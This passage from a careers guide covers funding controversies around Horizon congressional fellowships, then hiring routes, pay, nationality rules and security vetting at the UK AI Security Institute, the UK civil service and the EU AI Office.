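Politico documented the money, the placements and the ties to the companies, but it did not show that Open Philanthropy or Horizon had told any fellow what to advise, or that a fellow had changed a bill to suit them. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. The article's most direct evidence of lobbying was a licensing proposal that Jeff Alstott, a RAND Corporation researcher, said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. RAND also received Open Philanthropy money, but the article did not describe Alstott as a Horizon fellow.

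Some retellings went beyond the evidence. In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence across Washington", but Horizon's own website listed where its fellows worked. The critics were more justified in saying that people in Congress could learn little from the name Horizon about where the money came from.

A funder can also influence policy without giving instructions, by affecting who becomes a fellow. Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying the programme would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. The same document said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. This suggests the programme appealed particularly to people worried about such risks, but it doesn't prove that Horizon rejected others.

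### What has changed since

Horizon and its funding have both grown. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant. The figure comes from the Washington Examiner article, which renewed the criticism from the right after August 2025. Horizon told the newspaper it had many donors from across the political spectrum. When Politico asked in 2023 how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not answer, and the Examiner article doesn't give the share either.

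The Examiner focused on limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced a bill giving American customers priority for such chips. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, so the link is an inference. The newspaper counted nine congressional placements with Republicans and six with Democrats, which makes it hard to portray Horizon as serving one party.

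The legal basis appears to be the same as in 2023, and much still depends on each organisation's own rules. TechCongress has the clearest funding rules. It takes no corporate money, lets no single funder provide more than 25% of its budget, and gives funders no say in choosing or placing fellows.

Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours as well as Horizon. In 2023 it was the largest donor to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and gave more than $15 million to RAND, both of which have hosted Horizon fellows. An applicant could therefore get career advice, a salary and a placement from three organisations with the same funder. Sharing a funder doesn't make the advice wrong, but it is a reason to talk to former AAAS or TechCongress fellows as well.

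### Before accepting a place

A fellow should first find out who will pay the salary and what else that donor funds. It is best to share this with the host office before starting, particularly if the work will involve a law or company the donor has an interest in. A fellow who would be uncomfortable seeing the arrangement reported in a newspaper should ask for different work.

Conflict rules can also affect a fellow's other income and career. The 2023 AAAS agreement required people from industry to resign, rather than take leave, before they started. It also required them to get the host's permission before publishing anything about their fellowship work. TechCongress asks fellows to sign a statement that they have no conflicts of interest, including through the finances of a partner or dependants. Anyone with shares in an AI company should raise this before accepting.

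A fellow's host may matter more than the programme. TechCongress fellows mostly find their own office, and AAAS fellows can turn down a placement. It helps to ask a previous fellow what work they did and whether senior staff used it. Some congressional committees that handle secret material may be reluctant to take fellows, and AAAS says that waits for security clearances delay some of its placements.

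Few hosts can promise a permanent job, though the Examiner described two fellows who received offers to stay in government, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the Commerce Department bureau that handles export controls. An applicant can ask how many previous fellows an office has hired, whether it has money for a post, and whether it could hire a fellow directly or would have to advertise. If it would have to advertise, the fellow should start applying elsewhere several months before the funding ends.

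## Getting hired by the UK civil service or the European Commission

The UK's AISI and the EU's AI Office both hire specialists directly, and both belong to larger civil services that recruit generalists. For many applicants, the biggest difference is that AISI can sponsor visas for engineers from almost any country, while the AI Office hires only EU citizens, much as most US federal agencies hire only Americans.

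### How AISI hires without open competition

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government set up in 2023 to bring in technical experts. By June 2026 it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, the notice for its top job. The others worked in areas such as policy, operations and national security. The institute's *About* page put its funding at £66 million a year, several times the budget of its American counterpart.

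British departments normally have to fill civil service jobs through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates this, describes in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) how AISI got partial relief from the rule. AISI approached the Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted to hire were used to starting a job about a week after applying.

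The law lets the regulator exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. AISI's parent department argued that the team had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills. The regulator responded by piloting "class approvals", each covering a group of appointments that meet set conditions. AISI could use them to hire a few specialists.

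The conditions limit the types of role and how AISI recruits for them. Candidates must still pass technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reports regularly to the regulator, which checks that AISI is meeting the conditions. The regulator also publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 (director level) and above, so most engineers won't appear on the list.

The regulator later expanded the pilot and offered the same arrangement to other organisations. Its account is favourable, as expected from a regulator describing its own scheme, and gives no figures for how many people AISI hired this way or how long hiring them took. The regulator describes exceptions as a way to bring in scarce skills for a fixed period, so anyone offered a job this way should ask when the contract ends. AISI decides when to use an exception, so applicants should prepare for the ordinary process.

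### Interviews and pay

Applicants for technical jobs at the AI Security Institute (AISI) submit a CV and a short written statement, according to its *Careers* page. They then complete one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, and two to four interviews, including one with a senior leader. Non-technical applicants send a CV and have two to four interviews, sometimes with a presentation or take-home task. AISI doesn't require the rigid answer formats common in civil service interviews, in which candidates describe a situation, their task, what they did and the result.

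The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), a job notice that closed on August 30, shows one hiring process. Applicants sent a CV and a cover note of up to 500 words. Those who passed a screening interview did a take-home exercise and discussed it with someone in the role. The last steps were a behavioural interview and a 30-minute conversation with senior leadership. AISI reviewed applications as they arrived, so applying early helped.

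Technical staff receive a base salary and a technical allowance, which together make up their pay. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* page for its cyber team gave these ranges in November 2026:

| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £40,850 | £24,150–£34,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £48,540 | £36,460–£46,460 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £63,165 | £41,835–£51,835 |
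| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £76,475 | £48,525–£58,525 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £76,475 | £68,525 |

AISI makes pension contributions of 28.97% of base salary, excluding the allowance. At Level 7, this is about £22,000 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the same rate applied to total pay.

The split also means a higher base salary may not bring higher total pay. AISI's 2025 notice *Research Scientist* listed Level 7 with a base of £68,770 and a larger allowance, for the same total of £145,000.

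Security experts and software engineers of any seniority who can't find a suitable vacancy can register their interest on the cyber team's page, and AISI contacts them if a matching job comes up.

### Nationality and vetting

AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical jobs. For non-technical jobs, applicants must meet the civil service nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status. Meeting these rules doesn't give someone the right to work in the UK, so a Canadian policy analyst who qualifies as a Commonwealth citizen still needs a visa or another legal basis to work there.

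Some jobs also require a security clearance, which the UK grants through a process known as vetting. The government guidance *National security vetting* describes the levels that matter most here:

- **Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS):** checks of identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record. Every civil servant needs it, but it is not a formal clearance.
- **Counter Terrorist Check (CTC):** adds a security questionnaire and a search of Security Service (MI5) records.
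- **Security Check (SC)**, also known as Security Clearance: adds a check of credit and financial history, and allows regular access to secret material.
- **Developed Vetting (DV):** adds a full review of personal finances, a detailed interview and further enquiries with referees. It allows regular access to top secret material.

The department responsible for a post decides its clearance level. The guidance sets no minimum period of UK residence, but employers usually expect one because investigators need records they can check. AISI's careers page says CTC and SC usually require at least two years of recent UK residence and DV at least ten, but an early 2026 AISI notice gave two years for SC and about five for DV. The programme manager notice made SC a condition of appointment and said applicants should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years.

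These periods may be flexible. The Welsh parliament (the Senedd) asks its applicants about three years of residence, but its *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020) says a lack of residence is not necessarily a bar if the checks can still provide enough assurance. AISI is a different employer and need not follow this policy.

Suppose a software engineer in Brazil, who has never lived in the UK, wants to join AISI's cyber team. AISI can sponsor her visa, which would give her the right to work that the BPSS check requires. On its November page, the team required BPSS and strongly preferred people eligible for CTC. She could be a candidate for some jobs, but someone who had lived in the UK for two years would have an advantage.

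The programme manager job would probably be out of reach, because a visa doesn't replace the residence needed for SC clearance. If she moved to the UK in March 2027, she would have two years of UK residence in March 2029 and five in March 2032. Before doing a take-home test, she should ask which clearance the job needs on the first day, how firm the residence requirement is, and whether she could start with BPSS and apply for SC later.

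Applicants can't get security clearance in advance, because an employer has to sponsor the application. The government's guidance for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, gives no standard waiting time. It advises people not to leave their current job until the sponsor confirms both the clearance and a start date. Applicants who are refused clearance before receiving a job offer have no right of appeal.

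### New leaders and a new AI Taskforce

AISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, the former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced founding director Oliver Ilott in autumn 2025. In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped set up AISI, became director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) also reported that Nate Burnikell had been appointed chief strategy officer. By the end of November, AISI was describing de Zoete and Burnikell as its directors in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

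The technical leadership changed too. Jade Leung stepped back from her full-time jobs as AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) cited personal circumstances, and she stayed on in an advisory role. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist in June, but the careers page now lists him as a former chief scientist. Researchers applying to work with a particular person may want to check that the person is still there.

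In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in public services, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. AISI's website still named DSIT as its parent at the end of November.

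The new AI Taskforce directs the government's AI strategy and promotes the use of AI for economic growth and better public services, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports to the Prime Minister, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it. Ilott runs it as the senior civil servant, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported. Given its remit, the Taskforce is a better fit than AISI for someone who wants to work on general AI policy rather than study and test models.

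### The general route into the British civil service

The Fast Stream is the civil service's main graduate leadership programme. Applicants take online tests and then attend an assessment centre, and some specialisms also require a final interview. Recruitment usually opens in autumn for jobs that start the following September. In recent years, tens of thousands of people have competed for about a thousand places or fewer.

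Recruits apply for a specialism, such as policy, economics or digital work, and then move between postings. They can state preferences, but the programme decides where they go. Someone who joins to work on AI may spend a year or more on something else.

Applying directly for an advertised post gives applicants more control. The civil service's jobs website lists vacancies by department, and each notice sets out the duties and the skills the panel will assess. Applicants submit written evidence of those skills, and the best go on to an interview and pre-employment checks. People who had planned to apply to DSIT now have to look in several departments: the Cabinet Office for AI strategy, the enlarged culture department for online safety and government digital services, and the business department for science and innovation.

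The length of the hiring process varies. Sovereign AI, a government body that invests in British AI companies, took three months to choose its managing partner from more than 60 candidates. Its *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) describes five stages. A junior post may need fewer stages, but security checks can add to the wait.

Someone hired through a direct application could still end up with a different minister and different priorities. Two weeks after the government announced the end of DSIT, MPs on the science committee were still asking where its teams would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). The fact sheet describes transfers rather than dismissals, so the disruption was milder than the American cuts of 2025.

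Civil servants who start outside AI can also get into it by moving between departments. Ilott worked on Brexit and Covid and then in the Prime Minister's office before he helped found AISI, according to his government biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Burnikell's biography, *Nate Burnikell*, lists work on Covid, supply chains and housing for Ukrainian refugees before he became head of safety at the 2023 taskforce. Both had worked in units that the government set up to deal with urgent problems. They are unusually successful, so their careers don't show how often generalists get such a chance.

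### The AI Office's search for contract agents

On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents from the developers of the most advanced models, evaluate those models and fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible had 36 staff. At about the same time, AISI had more than 100 technical staff but no comparable power to fine companies.

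The European Commission had already invited applications in July for about 40 contract agent jobs that it expected to fill during 2027. They are mainly in two units, one for regulation and compliance and the other for AI safety. The 40 can't simply be added to the 36, because they cover more than one unit and some recruits may replace people who leave. According to the Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the jobs depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its longer-term budget for 2028–2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel recruitment.

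The call has four profiles. Contract agents belong to function groups, which set the level of the work and the pay scale. Group IV is the highest.

| Profile | Function group | What the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|
| Technology specialist | IV | Skills in an area such as model testing, security, software engineering, forecasting or the social effects of AI |
| Legal officer | IV | A law degree, plus two years' relevant experience with a master's or three with a bachelor's |
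| Operations specialist | IV | Experience of coordinating projects, managing processes or supporting enforcement |
| Paralegal | III | A relevant post-secondary diploma and two years' experience |

The technology profile also includes social scientists who can design surveys and experiments, economists who study AI adoption, and specialists in risks such as biological weapons or loss of control over AI. Legal officers need experience in EU digital, competition or product safety law, including practical work on compliance or investigations, so a lawyer who has only studied AI policy would not qualify.

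Every applicant must be a citizen of an EU country, so British and American applicants are ineligible unless they also hold an EU nationality. Applicants must also speak two official EU languages. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a separate call for an AI Office lawyer, requires at least C1 (advanced) in one and B2 (upper intermediate) in the other. English counts as one of the two, so an Irish applicant who speaks only English would have to learn another language first.

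### From registration to a contract

Applicants had until September 8, 2026 to fill in the AI Office's form and register in the contract agent database of the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), which runs selection for the EU institutions. They did not need to have passed a test by that date.

The Commission keeps the forms and searches them whenever a job becomes vacant. It may then invite the best matches to an interview, to CAST (a computer-based multiple-choice test for contract agents), or to both. Candidates must pass the test before they start work, but passing doesn't guarantee a job. For the lawyer post, the Commission planned to interview in English and possibly a second language, and to notify only the people it chose for interview.

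Someone who met the September deadline might start in early 2027 or still be waiting at the end of the year. Silence doesn't necessarily mean rejection, but applicants should keep looking for other work. People who missed the deadline can still register for CAST and watch for separate vacancies.

The successful candidate provides documents, has a medical check and moves to Brussels. The first contract lasts one year, and recruits in function group IV have a nine-month probationary period. The Commission can renew the contract up to a total of six years. Some contract agents elsewhere in the EU institutions can get permanent contracts, including those in certain bodies that the EU calls "offices". The AI Office isn't one of these bodies, despite its name, and both of its 2026 calls set the six-year limit.

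Pay consists of a basic salary, which depends on grade and experience, and allowances for staff who have families or have moved from another country. Staff pay an EU tax on their salaries. Neither call gives a salary in euros, so a candidate should ask for the proposed grade, step and take-home pay before accepting. Anyone who owns shares in an AI company should also ask about the conflict of interest rules.

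### Permanent posts and traineeships

The usual way to become a permanent EU official is to pass an EPSO competition. Some competitions are for specialists, and others are for generalists who could work in almost any policy area. EPSO doesn't run a suitable competition every year, and the process can take a year or more. Candidates who pass go on a reserve list, from which the institutions choose people to interview. Some people on the list never get an offer, and an offer may come from a department that doesn't work on AI.

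Competitions therefore suit people who want a long career in the EU institutions more than those who want to enforce the AI Act soon. A post won through a competition is more secure than a contract agent post, and officials can later move between policy areas without losing their permanent status.

The Blue Book traineeship is the Commission's main programme for people early in their careers. It is paid, lasts five months and begins in March or October. Applicants need a degree, and most places go to EU citizens. The Commission draws up a pool of suitable candidates, and its departments choose trainees from it. Applicants can name the departments they prefer, including DG CONNECT, which contains the AI Office, but they aren't guaranteed a place in one of them.

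Trainees can learn how the Commission works and meet the people who hire contract agents, but a traineeship doesn't lead automatically to a job. Trainees who want to stay should register for CAST early in the five-month traineeship. Someone who then becomes a contract agent at the AI Office has up to six years to pass a competition for a permanent post.
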